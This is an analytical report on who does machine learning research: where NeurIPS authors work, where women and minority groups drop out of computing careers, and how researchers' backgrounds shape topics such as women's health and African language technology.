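Groups that make up a large share of the field can still face barriers. Sheehan and Zhuang cited a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

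The category "Asian" also hides differences between groups. It combines Chinese and Indian Americans with groups such as Filipino and Cambodian Americans, who may be scarce in the field even if the category's overall share is high.

### Where researchers work

The Economist also counted the lead authors of the 2025 NeurIPS papers by the country they worked in. Of the 5,763 lead authors, 2,152 worked in China and 1,810 in the United States, together 69%. The population shares below are rounded from United Nations estimates.

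| Place of work | Lead authors | Share | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% | 4% | 7.5 |
| China | 2,152 | 37.3% | 17% | 2.2 |
| South-East Asia | 166 | 2.9% | 8.5% | 0.34 |
| India | 28 | 0.5% | 18% | 0.03 |
| Latin America | 9 | 0.16% | 8% | 0.02 |
| Africa | 2 | 0.03% | 19% | 0.002 |

Africa had two lead authors, one in South Africa and one in Kenya. Latin America had nine, three each in Brazil, Chile and Colombia. South-East Asia had 166, but 157 of them worked in Singapore, one of the world's richest countries. Vietnam had eight and Malaysia one. Indonesia, Nigeria, Mexico and Egypt had none.

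Whether the claim about place holds depends on how China is classified. China is industrialised, but its average income is far below that of the United States or western Europe. Industrialised countries including China had about 99% of the lead authors, while rich countries excluding China had about 62%. All the other poor and middle-income countries together had 57 lead authors, or 1%. People working in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and most of South-East Asia are the most clearly missing from this research.

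These numbers depend partly on the counting method. A count of lead authors credits each paper to one country. An analysis described in the South China Morning Post's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026) gave every institution on a paper a full point, which favours countries whose institutions often collaborate. Counts by workplace also credit the host country with emigrants' work, so a Nigerian researcher at a Canadian university adds to Canada's total.

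Broader definitions change the results, especially for India. In Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors for 2025, which leaves out China, India ranked second with 50,460, behind the United States with about 220,500 and just ahead of Germany with 48,520. The United Kingdom had 34,370, Canada 31,450 and France 18,820. Brazil, the only Latin American country listed, had 11,100, and Singapore, the only one in South-East Asia, had 6,610. None of the 21 countries listed is in Africa.

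India is a major source of AI workers but produces few of the papers at NeurIPS, the leading conference. It has 48% as many AI professionals as the United States in a count quoted by Vargas-Solar, but only 1.5% as many lead authors at NeurIPS. In Stanford HAI's broad count, India has 23% as many authors and inventors as the United States. That is about 3.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States and 110 in Switzerland.

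### Why the work stays in a few places

Lack of computing power is one cause. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and even a modest new method usually has to outperform existing ones in repeated experiments before reviewers will accept it. A researcher without enough chips must choose a smaller problem, find a partner who has them or move elsewhere.

Most of this computing equipment is in a few countries and belongs to a few companies. Stanford HAI counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of those.

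China has more lead authors at NeurIPS than the United States, even though American researchers have better access to the most advanced chips, so computing power can't fully explain the differences between countries. About two-fifths of China's university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share, which gives it a very large supply of graduates.

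High pay draws researchers to places that already have many employers. The median advertised salary of $223,000 for technical staff at American AI labs is far more than most universities in poorer countries can offer. Chinese authorities compete through schemes such as the Qiming Plan, which offers returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, along with research grants and help with housing. Once researchers gather in a city, companies open offices there to hire them, which gives other researchers a reason to come. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) studied the 2025 NeurIPS papers and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs.

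Visa rules limit who can take those jobs. From 2018, Chinese students faced new restrictions and long delays when renewing American visas, and some could not be sure of finishing their degrees. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, although visas are only one possible reason.

Tighter American visa rules shift AI work to some countries more than others. A Chinese graduate who can't get a visa can join a large AI industry at home, but a Kenyan graduate has few comparable employers at home. India falls between the two. Nearly all the Indian-educated researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample had gone abroad, while a fifth of those in its 2022 sample were working in India.

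Presenting a paper in person at a conference can also mean paying for registration, a long flight and a hotel, and the author may need a visa. A well-funded laboratory in Zurich can cover this from a grant, while a lecturer in Nairobi may have to pay several months' salary. The 2025 NeurIPS meeting was in San Diego, with satellite events in cities including Mexico City and Copenhagen, which shortened the journey for some authors. These costs probably matter less than access to computing power or jobs, because they affect people who already have a paper to present. But they may also stop some researchers from submitting, and those researchers don't appear in counts of accepted papers.

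## Where the gaps open: study, hiring, promotion and leaving

A career in machine learning is a chain of steps: choosing a degree, finishing it, perhaps taking a doctorate, getting a job, winning promotion and staying. A group's share of the field falls at a step only if its members pass that step less often than other people do. If women are a share s₁ of the people before a step and s₂ of those after it, then women pass it r times as often as everyone else, where

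r = [s₂ / (1 − s₂)] / [s₁ / (1 − s₁)]

An r of 1 means that the step leaves women's share unchanged. The choice of degree has by far the lowest r of any step in education, at about 0.24. Women earn about 58% of all US bachelor's degrees, but only 25.1% of those in computer science, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor’s Programs*. A female graduate is therefore roughly a quarter as likely as a male graduate to have studied computer science.

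### From bachelor's degree to doctorate

The most detailed figures by stage come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The association invited 226 university departments and schools, and 141 replied, eight of them Canadian. Degree figures are for the academic year 2024–25 and new-student figures are for 2025–26. The table draws on the bachelor's figures and on the association's *Doctoral Programs*. The last column covers only residents whose race the departments recorded.

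| Stage | Women | Black, Hispanic and Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science undergraduates | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Doctoral applications, all computing | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Doctoral offers, all computing | 26.4% | 13.8% |
| New computer science doctoral students | 24.0% | 12.9% |
| All computer science doctoral students | 25.0% | 12.6% |
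| Computer science doctorates | 23.6% | 7.6% |

Women's share is 25% at the bachelor's degree and 24% at the doctorate, so most of the doctoral shortfall from half exists before anyone applies for a doctorate.

Women received a larger share of offers than of applications, which gives an r of 1.15 for admission. About three-quarters of the difference comes from domestic applicants, among whom women sent 24.0% of applications and received 30.2% of offers. Among international applicants, the figures were 23.7% and 24.7%.

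This doesn't prove that departments favour women, because the women who apply may have better records than the men or apply more often to programmes that admit a larger fraction of applicants. The association doesn't split applications by field, but women are 45.7% of new doctoral students in information. If information schools are easier to enter than computer science departments, women would do better overall even if every school treated men and women alike.

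The fall in women's share from 26.4% of offers to 24.0% of new students is also partly an artefact, because only the offers figure includes computer engineering and information as well as computer science. Across all three fields, women were 25.2% of new students and 25.0% of new doctorates.

The rows cover different groups of people. The Computing Research Association points out that a degree awarded in 2025 reflects an admission decision made years earlier. Also, most new doctoral students are nonresidents, who usually took their first degree in another country. Among residents alone, women's share again drops slightly, from 25.4% of bachelor's degrees in the three fields to 24.0% of doctoral applications. The application figures count someone who applies to ten departments ten times. They also come from 125 departments, while 141 reported offers, and larger research universities may reply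 more reliably than others.

Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people make up about a third of the US population but are already underrepresented among computing undergraduates, and their share falls again at several later steps. It doesn't fall at doctoral admission, where they sent 12.6% of domestic applications and received 13.8% of offers. However, departments had no record of race for 44% of the applicants and 31% of the offers, so the small rise means little.

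The larger falls happen during the degree courses. In 2025, departments had 3.5 Asian residents enrolled for each one who earned a computer science bachelor's degree. The ratio was 3.7 for white residents, 5.6 for Hispanic residents and 6.7 for Black residents. A four-year course with steady intake and no dropouts would have about four students per graduate. The higher ratios for Black and Hispanic students may mean that more of them leave, switch subject or take longer to finish. Recent classes may also include more of them, in which case their share of degrees will soon rise.

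At doctoral level, these groups were 12.6% of enrolled students but earned 41 of the 537 doctorates that went to residents of known race. A share equal to their enrolment would have been about 68. A recent rise in their share of new students probably does not explain the gap, because the newest class has almost the same make-up as the whole student body. Poor records are a likelier explanation, since departments reported neither race nor residency for 410 graduates. If the records are sound, computing departments lose Black and Hispanic doctoral students, or take longer to graduate them, at a stage when they lose few women.

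### Why fewer women choose computing

One explanation is that women and men tend to have different interests. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) pooled career-interest questionnaires from about half a million people. Men leaned towards working with things and women towards working with people, by 0.93 standard deviations, so about 82% of men prefer things more strongly than the average woman does. Men were also more interested in engineering, by 1.11 standard deviations, and in mathematics, by 0.34.

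In the Taulbee figures, women earned a larger share of bachelor's degrees in subjects further from hardware: 18.3% in computer engineering, 25.1% in computer science and 39.8% in information. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank, found that the split between men's and women's college subjects had changed very little in fifty years, with men still the majority in engineering and computer science.

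Women's share of US computing degrees has been much less stable than that. It nearly tripled in the 13 years to 1983–84 and had halved by 2007–08, and women's basic interests are unlikely to have changed so much and then changed back. Questionnaires also record interests that people have already formed, so they can't show whether those interests come from temperament, upbringing or a sense of which jobs are open to people like them.

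Comparisons between countries haven't settled the matter. In *The Gender-Equality Paradox in STEM Education* (2018), Stoet and Geary reported that women tended to earn a smaller share of science and technology degrees in countries with more gender equality. They suggested that women in richer countries can afford to follow their interests, while women in poorer ones need a well-paid profession. Richardson and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the published figures from the method described, and found that the pattern depended on which measure of equality they used. Stoet and Geary then issued a correction but stood by their conclusion.

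Stereotypes about who belongs in computing are a second explanation, which researchers have tested in experiments. Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues (2009), in *Ambient Belonging*, asked students about their interest in computer science while they sat in a room with either *Star Trek* posters and video games or nature pictures and ordinary books. Women were less interested than men in the first room but not in the second. Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes About Interests Start Early*, told eight- and nine-year-olds that girls were less interested than boys in one of two computing activities, then let them choose between the two. Only about a third of the girls chose the activity that girls were said to find less interesting.

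Because the rooms and activity labels were assigned at random, these results show that stereotypes affect stated interest. But the researchers measured that interest within minutes, and an eight-year-old girl will meet many other influences before she picks a degree, so the experiments don't show how much of the national gap comes from stereotypes. The stereotype explanation does fit the history better than fixed interests do. If a field with few women looks like a field for men, a temporary fall in the number of women can discourage women in the next class from joining, which keeps the number low.

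A third explanation is unequal schooling. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, participation in US high school computer science varies by state, race, income, school size, disability and gender. Girls mostly attend the same schools as boys, so a lack of courses can't by itself explain the gender gap. A lack of courses could explain much more of the gap between racial groups, who often attend different schools.

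In *Computer Science for All?*, Liu, Conrad and Blazar (2024) estimated the effect of high school computer science courses by using their gradual spread across Maryland. Taking a course raised a student's chance of earning a computer science degree by about 5 percentage points, and the gain was larger for girls, Black students and students from poorer families. The estimate holds only if schools that added courses early were not already changing in other ways. Girls and Black students were also less likely to take the courses when their school offered them, so an optional course can increase the number of computer science graduates in every group without closing the gaps between groups.

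### Looking for work and getting hired

Women's share falls again in the year after graduation. In LinkedIn data published by the World Economic Forum (2025), women were 35.5% of people who graduated in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in 2017, but 29.6% of those in such jobs a year later. The ratio of women to men therefore fell by about 24% (r = 0.76). The figure for computing alone could be quite different, because these subjects include biology, whose graduates are often women and often go into medicine or teaching.

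Some of the fall in women's share comes before any employer makes a decision. Researchers at the business school IMD examined job applications and found that women were significantly less likely than men to apply for a job in another city, especially if the job required skills in emerging technology. The gap for such jobs almost disappeared when they were in the applicant's own city. Because AI jobs cluster in a few expensive cities, having to move could keep many women out. This finding does not show how employers treat applicants.

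To test whether employers discriminate, researchers send them invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count the replies. In Riach and Rich's *An Experimental Investigation of Sexual Discrimination in Hiring in the English Labor Market* (2006), men who applied for programming jobs received fewer positive replies than women. Birkelund, Lancee and colleagues studied several occupations, including software development, in six countries for *Gender Discrimination in Hiring* (2022). They found no country in which employers discriminated against women on average.

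These results match a wider trend. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trajectory of Discrimination*, combined 85 such experiments from 1976 to 2020. Employers used to prefer men for jobs that mostly men do, but that preference shrank and, after about 2009, slightly reversed.

Applicants with excellent grades are an exception. Quadlin (2018), in *The Mark of a Woman's Record*, sent 2,106 applications from fictional new graduates to US employers. Men with top grades got nearly twice as many replies as women with top grades, and about three times as many among mathematics graduates. Mathematics is a common route into data science, so this result is more worrying for the field than the averages are, although it comes from one part of one experiment.

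Tests for racial and ethnic discrimination give less mixed results. In a review of US experiments since 1989, Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017) found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, with no sign that the gap had narrowed over time. For *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, Oreopoulos (2011) sent thousands of résumés to Toronto employers, some of them for programming jobs. Applicants with English names got over a third more callbacks than applicants with the same Canadian education and experience but Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names. So even groups that are numerous in computing can face discrimination when they apply.

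None of these experiments tested machine learning jobs specifically. They also measure only the first reply, so they miss interviews, pay offers and hiring through personal contacts, which may account for much of the hiring at small, well-connected laboratories.

Two well-known experiments on university hiring had opposite results. Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012) asked 127 science professors to rate an application for a laboratory manager's job. The professors judged the applicant more competent and proposed a higher salary when the name was John instead of Jennifer. Williams and Ceci (2015) asked 873 professors in fields including engineering to choose between candidates for an assistant professorship, and they preferred women by about two to one. Part of the difference may be that the candidates in the second study were all outstanding. Professors may doubt a woman with an average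 record but compete for one with an excellent record. However, Quadlin's result for top graduates is evidence against this explanation.

Actual appointments in computing are closer to the second study's findings. Women hold 28.3% of assistant professorships, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics*, and earn 23.6% of new doctorates. Universities aren't losing women at the point of appointment, although the comparison is inexact because many assistant professors earned their doctorates some years ago or outside North America.

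### Acceptance of research papers

Papers at leading conferences influence who gets research jobs. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) examines submissions to the ICLR conference, including nearly all of the 2,560 papers submitted for 2020. The researchers identified the gender of each paper's first author, who has usually done most of the work, and last author, who is usually the senior researcher. They used the pronouns on personal websites, or first names where they found no pronouns.

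ICLR accepted 23.5% of papers with a woman as first author and 27.1% of those with a man. Reviewers scored the women's papers 0.16 points lower on average (p = 0.085). If reviewers scored men and women alike, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve. The acceptance gap is even weaker evidence, because only about 270 papers had a woman as first author and chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in five. The researchers found no large gap for last authors.

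Choice of topic doesn't explain the difference. If women had kept their own topics but had men's acceptance rate within each, ICLR would have accepted 27.8% of their papers in the labelled topics, instead of the actual 22.1%. The senior reviewers who make the final decisions don't seem to be responsible either, since they treated men's and women's papers alike when the scores were the same. Any bias would have to be in the scores, but ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, who could have known an author's gender only by recognising the work or finding it online.

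The lower scores could instead reflect weaker papers. Citation counts are evidence against this for first authors, since women's papers had received an average of 6.2 citations by mid-2020 and men's 4.4. For last authors, however, women's papers averaged 4.2 and men's 4.7. A handful of famous papers can shift such averages, so they are a poor measure of quality.

Review could account for only a small part of women's underrepresentation at ICLR. At men's acceptance rate, women would have had about ten more papers accepted. Women were first authors of 10.6% of the papers but made up 23.2% of US doctoral students in computer science. This comparison is loose, because many ICLR authors work in companies or outside the United States, but it suggests that most of the gap opens before submission.

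### Promotion and top posts

Among computing professors, women's share falls with rank, from 28.3% of assistant professors to 23.2% of associate professors and 20.3% of full professors. Their share is higher among teaching professors, at 34.0%. The ranks again contain different generations, and a full professor may have earned a doctorate thirty years ago, when fewer women did. In departments that reported every year, women's share of full professors rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025, as one would expect if younger classes with more women are moving up. Only a study that follows the same people over time could show whether women are also promoted less often.

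The racial mix changes with rank in a similar way. Among residents of known race, white people are 39% of assistant professors and 61% of full professors. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people together are 6% of assistant professors and 3% of full professors.

For companies, the broadest evidence is LinkedIn's 2026 study of 27 countries. It covers about 15,000 companies with at least 50 members on the site, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management, and counts a company as an AI firm if at least a tenth of its staff are AI talent under LinkedIn's current definition. LinkedIn reported three gaps:

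- Women's share is about 10 percentage points lower in AI roles than in other roles.
- It is about 5 points lower at AI firms than at other companies.
- It is about 15 points lower in top executive posts than in the jobs below them.

Fortune (2026) described the first two gaps as 10% and 5% rather than 10 and 5 percentage points, which understates them. If women held 40% of other jobs, a share 10% lower would be 36%, but a share 10 points lower would be 30%.

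The journalist Josie Cox reported that the study's model adjusts for "factors including country and role type". The gaps therefore don't arise merely because AI firms are concentrated in countries with fewer working women, or employ more engineers. But unless the model also adjusts for degree and years of experience, part of each gap could come from the earlier choice of subject rather than from the unfair treatment that LinkedIn's term "penalties" suggests.

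The first gap opens at entry to AI work, where women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI firms. The last gap, in leadership, also exists outside AI. Across all industries, women are 44% of the workforce and 31% of leaders, according to LinkedIn figures reported in Business Chief's *Women's Leadership Growth Stalls Across Global Markets*. Women with AI backgrounds hold 13% of executive posts at AI firms, compared with about 19% for women in other sectors. Roughly 6 percentage points of the shortage at the top are therefore specific to AI, and AI firms share the rest with other employers.

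Adding up the barriers' separate effects fits the numbers about as well as Cox's claim that each barrier compounds the others. Subtracting 10, 5 and 15 percentage points from women's 44% share of the workforce leaves 14%, close to the 13% that LinkedIn observed.

Among senior AI jobs, higher pay doesn't always mean a smaller share of women. Women hold 26% of "Director of AI" jobs, which pay around $300,000 a year, the same as their share of all new AI hires in the United States. They hold only 20% of "Head of AI" jobs, which typically pay less, at $236,000.

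In Europe, women's share of technology jobs varies by the kind of job as well as by level. *Why women are disappearing from Europe’s tech workforce*, by Desmarais, describes a 2026 report for which the consulting firm McKinsey studied 4 million LinkedIn profiles of technology workers in the European Union. Women held 54% of jobs in design and 39% in product management, but these jobs seldom lead to executive posts. Women made up 13% of managers in technology companies and 8% of executives.

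### Leaving

Young, Wajcman and Sprejer (2021) studied nearly 20,000 career profiles of people in data science and AI in *Where are the Women?*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for those fields. Women in the technology industry changed jobs more often than men and were more likely to leave the industry, even though they had more formal qualifications. Women were also more likely to work in analytics, which has less status and pay than machine learning.

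Profiles show that someone changed jobs but seldom why. The study probably overstates the loss to the field, because a data scientist who goes from a software company to a hospital has left the technology industry but is still a data scientist. It also describes the job market before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and both openings and layoffs were very different then from what they became.

Surveys can ask for reasons, but a fair sample is hard to reach. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of AI workers conducted between November 2023 and March 2024 by members of several affinity groups, which are organisations run by and for underrepresented people in the field. About 61% of the 796 complete responses came from women, who make up closer to a quarter of the field, because the organisers recruited largely through the groups' own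 mailing lists and events.

Most respondents were satisfied with their employer, but 19% had thought about leaving for reasons to do with diversity and inclusion at least several times a year. The paper's counts work out to 15% of men and 21% of everyone else, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If women had made up 22% of the sample, the share the researchers use as an estimate for the field, the overall figure would have been about 16%. That adjustment can't correct for people who feel strongly about the subject being more likely to respond.

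Disability made a clearer difference than gender. The 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition thought about leaving significantly more often than other respondents. Nearly half of them did not feel comfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer, and about four in ten were not confident they could ask for adjustments without harming their career.

Race was harder to assess. White respondents reported about as many bad experiences as some minority groups, but most white respondents were women, who reported worse experiences than men. When Abdulsalam and colleagues separated the respondents by gender, racial minorities reported worse experiences, especially among women. The survey covered only people who were in the field or had recently left, so it missed those who left years ago, whose reasons matter most. Thinking about leaving an employer is also very different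 from leaving AI.

McKinsey's European report identified workplace culture as the main reason women leave technology jobs. Just under half of the women it surveyed had experienced sexism or bias in the previous year, and 82% said they had to prove themselves more than male colleagues did. It also estimated that women each do 200 hours of unrewarded work a year, such as organising events and settling disputes. Flexible and remote work, which employers often introduce to keep parents, slowed some women's careers.

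Desmarais also reported that women's share of core technology jobs in Europe fell by 3 points in one year, to 19%. A real change of that size is unlikely, because if the number of men had stayed the same, about one woman in six would have had to leave without being replaced. A simpler explanation is that McKinsey changed which profiles it counted.

Complaints about culture don't by themselves show why women leave technology more than they leave other work, because women in law or finance might have similar complaints. *Why Do Women Leave Science and Engineering?* (Hunt, 2016) addressed this by comparing fields in large US surveys of graduates. Relative to men, women left engineering at a higher rate than they left other fields. Dissatisfaction with pay and promotion explained about 60% of that excess. Family reasons explained little of it, because they led women to leave other fields just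 as often.

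## How the make-up of the workforce affects which problems are studied

Researchers are more likely to notice a problem that they, their families or their neighbours have. Linda Griffith, a professor at MIT, studies endometriosis, which has affected her own life. In this painful and often misdiagnosed condition, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. D'Ignazio and Klein's "privilege hazard" concerned faults that a team overlooks in its product, but the same reasoning applies earlier, when researchers decide what to work on. If most researchers lead similar lives, some problems may never attract a researcher.

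Differences in experience change which problems are studied only if researchers are free to follow their interests and others would not take up the neglected topics anyway. Junior team members seldom have that freedom, and people without direct experience of a problem can still study it, as some men do with endometriosis. Medical patents allow a fairly direct test of this effect because the records show who made each invention and whom it was meant to help.

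### Patents for women's health

*Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019) found that patents with at least one woman among the inventors were 19% more likely to focus on women's health, and those with a woman as lead inventor were 26% more likely. The study covered about 441,000 US drug and medical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. The researchers inferred gender from first names, accepting a name only if it belonged to one gender at least 95% of the time. They used National Library of Medicine software to tag patents whose opening text dealt with female or male bodies and diseases.

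In the final version, *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), the difference between all-female and all-male teams was 35%. Koning wrote in The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent* that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have led to about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. That implies roughly 54,000 such inventions in the data. If the total number of patents had stayed the same, the share focused on women would have risen from about 12% to 14%. This would matter to many patients, but it would change the direction of medical invention only modestly.

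The difference between female and male inventors appeared even within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder that both sexes get, so women's greater tendency to go into gynaecology cannot fully explain it. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020), in *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, tested this more strictly by following each combination of disease and technology over time and removing any change that affected a whole disease or a whole technology in a given year. When women's share of the inventors in an area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points.

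The increase appeared only where women led the teams. Having more women in supporting roles made no difference. This pattern fits the idea that people need authority before their interests can affect the work. It is also some evidence against the reverse explanation, that new funding for women's health drew women into the area, because such funding would probably have drawn in junior women too. That explanation remains possible, since inventors weren't randomly assigned to areas.

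The share of medical patents focused on women's health rose from about 9.5% to 13.5% over the period. Koning and colleagues credited nearly half of the rise to patents with women inventors, so the rest must have come largely from all-male teams. Work on men's diseases did not appear to slow down.

Koning and colleagues limited their argument to medicine, where bodily differences affect who benefits, and said they would not extend it to innovation as a whole. The limit matters for machine learning because some advances, such as a system that reads mammograms, have an obvious group of beneficiaries, while others, such as a faster way to train any neural network, do not.

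### Race, gender and topic in American research

In *Intersectional inequalities in science*, Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022) studied a much wider range of work, covering 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 and 1.6 million first authors based in the United States. They inferred gender from names and race from surnames, using the 2010 census to divide each author between racial groups. If 70% of people with a surname are Black and 30% are white, an author with that surname counts as 0.7 of a Black author and 0.3 of a white one. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so this method mixes the two groups and probably understates the differences between them.

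A statistical model sorted articles into topics by the words that tend to occur together. Black authors were especially common in work on racial discrimination, African American culture and health disparities, and Latino authors in work on immigration and political identity. Women of all groups were most common in work on subjects such as pregnancy, nursing, families and gender-based violence. Asian authors were the most concentrated group, in topics such as stock markets, firms, proteins and cells. Few of these topics have an obvious link to personal experience, so concentration alone doesn't show that people are studying their own lives.

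Kozlowski and colleagues also estimated that if authors over the previous 40 years had matched the 2010 population, there would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence and 18% more on mental health. The calculation assumes that the missing researchers would have chosen topics in the same proportions as existing researchers from their group. This is doubtful, because people who enter a field despite obstacles may be unusually committed to certain subjects, and a larger group would probably study a wider range of topics. Kozlowski and colleagues themselves called the exercise coarse.

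The detailed topic analysis covered health, the social sciences, the humanities and professional fields, but not computer science. It supports the general mechanism but gives no estimate for AI.

### New ideas and how far they spread

A newcomer's idea changes a field only if other people take it up. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied about 1.2 million US doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They treated a thesis as novel if it was the first to link two scientific concepts, then counted how often later theses repeated the link. One of their examples is a thesis that first linked "HIV" with "monkeys". The typical thesis introduced four new links, and about half of all new links were never reused.

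Women and nonwhite students introduced more new links between concepts than men and white students in the same discipline, university and year, but later authors reused their links less often. This was partly because women connected concepts from more distant fields, and such links are reused less often whoever makes them.

Novel work brought smaller career rewards to students whose gender was in the minority in their discipline. They were 3.5% less likely than students of the majority gender to become research faculty if their thesis was of median novelty, and 9.5% less likely if it was two standard deviations more novel.

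The National Association of Scholars, an American group that campaigns against diversity programmes, objected in *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science* that a new combination of ideas need not be an advance. This is a fair criticism of the measure, because Hofstra and colleagues compared theses of equal novelty without separately measuring quality. They therefore couldn't show that readers ignored good ideas because of who had them.

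Newer work also casts doubt on the claim that women are more innovative in general. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2026) analysed 261,452 single-author papers by US researchers. It measured unusual combinations of concepts separately from unusual combinations of cited journals, which indicate that an author has drawn on distant fields. Women's papers combined journals in more unusual ways, while men's combined concepts in slightly more unusual ways. Hofstra's study also measured new combinations of concepts and found the opposite, but it used theses rather than published papers and scored novelty differently.

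Women's papers appeared in lower-impact journals than men's equally surprising papers, though the gap was smaller for more surprising work. Biliotti and colleagues included only authors whose names suggested that they were white or Hispanic, because software guesses those authors' gender more reliably, so their results provide little evidence about race. Both studies suggest that hiring people with different interests may change a field less than expected from their numbers if journals and hiring committees reward those interests less.

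### Who studies what in AI

In language technology, women make up a much larger share of fairness researchers than of researchers on most other topics. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, searched the field's main archive of papers for 15 keywords and took the 50 highest-ranked authors for each. He determined their gender from the pronouns in professional biographies and similar pages, which avoids the errors of guessing from names. Women averaged 34.7% of the authors for the three fairness keywords and 17.8% for the other twelve.

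| Keyword | Women among the top 50 authors |
|---|---|
| Bias | 40% |
| Ethics | 34% |
| Fairness | 30% |
| Question answering | 40% |
| Language models | 22% |
| Machine translation | 12% |
| Speech recognition | 8% |

With 150 authors in one group and 600 in the other, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But women made up as large a share of authors in question answering, a standard technical topic, as in bias. Their share for the other eleven technical keywords ranged from 8% to 22%.

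Tint's sample cannot support his further claim that the field's gains in diversity are concentrated in fairness research. It takes 50 authors per keyword regardless of the topic's size, so it shows women's share of each topic but not how women divide their time between topics. Fairness is a small part of language technology, and most women in the field may well work on something else. Even in his sample, about 107 women appeared under technical keywords and 52 under fairness keywords.

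*Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found similar variation across AI as a whole, using the Google Scholar profiles of 78,000 AI researchers with at least 100 citations each. Women made up 27% of researchers in language processing, 22% in human-computer interaction, about 16% in computer vision and 13% in robotics. These shares leave out half of the researchers, many of them East Asian or Indian, because their first names did not indicate gender clearly enough.

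Ding and colleagues also compared the wording of about 91,000 abstracts. Those with a woman as first author used words such as "she" and "women" 44% more often than the average abstract. Such words are rare in AI papers, so the difference amounts to at most about one extra mention per 100 abstracts. On the study's automated measures, men and women were equally likely to propose a new dataset, a new task or a method that beat earlier results. Ding and colleagues warned against basing decisions on these correlations.

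In 2019, the British innovation foundation Nesta published a study of AI preprints by Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia. They expected mixed-gender teams to consider a wider range of issues, as they explained in *AI is in danger of becoming too male*, an article in The Conversation. To test this, they represented each paper's text as numbers, so that papers with similar wording were placed close together. Nesta reported that, among British papers from 2012 and 2015, those with at least one woman as co-author were more applied and socially aware, with distinctive terms such as "fairness", "mental", "health" and "personality".

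Team size could produce this pattern even if women and men had the same interests. If 14% of authors are women and teams form at random, a paper with two authors has about a 26% chance of including at least one woman, and a paper with eight has about a 70% chance. Applied work in hospitals or cities often needs large teams, while one or two people can write a paper on theory. Women who published on AI were also more likely to come from biology, education or the social side of computing than from mathematics, so their topics may reflect their training. A fairer test would compare teams of the same size in the same field.

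### African languages and the Masakhane network

Language gives a clearer case, because a researcher who doesn't speak Wolof can't easily tell whether a Wolof translation is any good. Africa has about 2,000 languages. In 2019 Google Translate offered 13 of them besides Arabic, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages by how much data researchers had for each. The lowest class, with almost no data, held 88% of the languages. The highest held only seven, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa.

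A translation system learns from matching sentences in two languages. For many African languages, the main source of these was religious text, such as the Bible and the publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses. A system trained on this text learns the vocabulary of scripture and translates news reports and text messages poorly. Researchers also had few agreed test sets, so they couldn't tell whether one method worked better than another.

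Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in Zulu, began in 2019 as an open online network for machine translation of African languages. Its organisers wrote a program that trained a translation model on Google's free cloud computers. Participants could run it from a browser for their own language and get help from others at weekly online meetings. By February 2020 the network had 144 participants from 17 African countries. Some were experienced researchers, and others were translators, students or speakers with no training in machine learning, who collected text or judged the results.

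*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reported that participants had produced benchmark results for more than 30 languages and that speakers had checked the translations for about a third of them. For *MasakhaNER* (2021), members labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages, and a second version in 2022 covered 20. Computers need to recognise these names to search or summarise text.

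When a language has no labelled examples, researchers train a system on another language, usually English, and apply it unchanged. For the second version, Masakhane's researchers also tested many alternatives to English, which few people outside the network had reason to do. Choosing the best source language for each of the 20 languages improved accuracy by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with English. The best choice was often another African language, for which labelled examples had only just become available.

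Speakers also found faults in data that larger organisations had collected automatically from the web. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, many of them Masakhane participants, checked samples from 205 collections of text, each supposedly in one language or language pair. At least 15 contained no usable text. The collections had been public for some time before this audit, and anyone who could read the languages could have noticed the problem.

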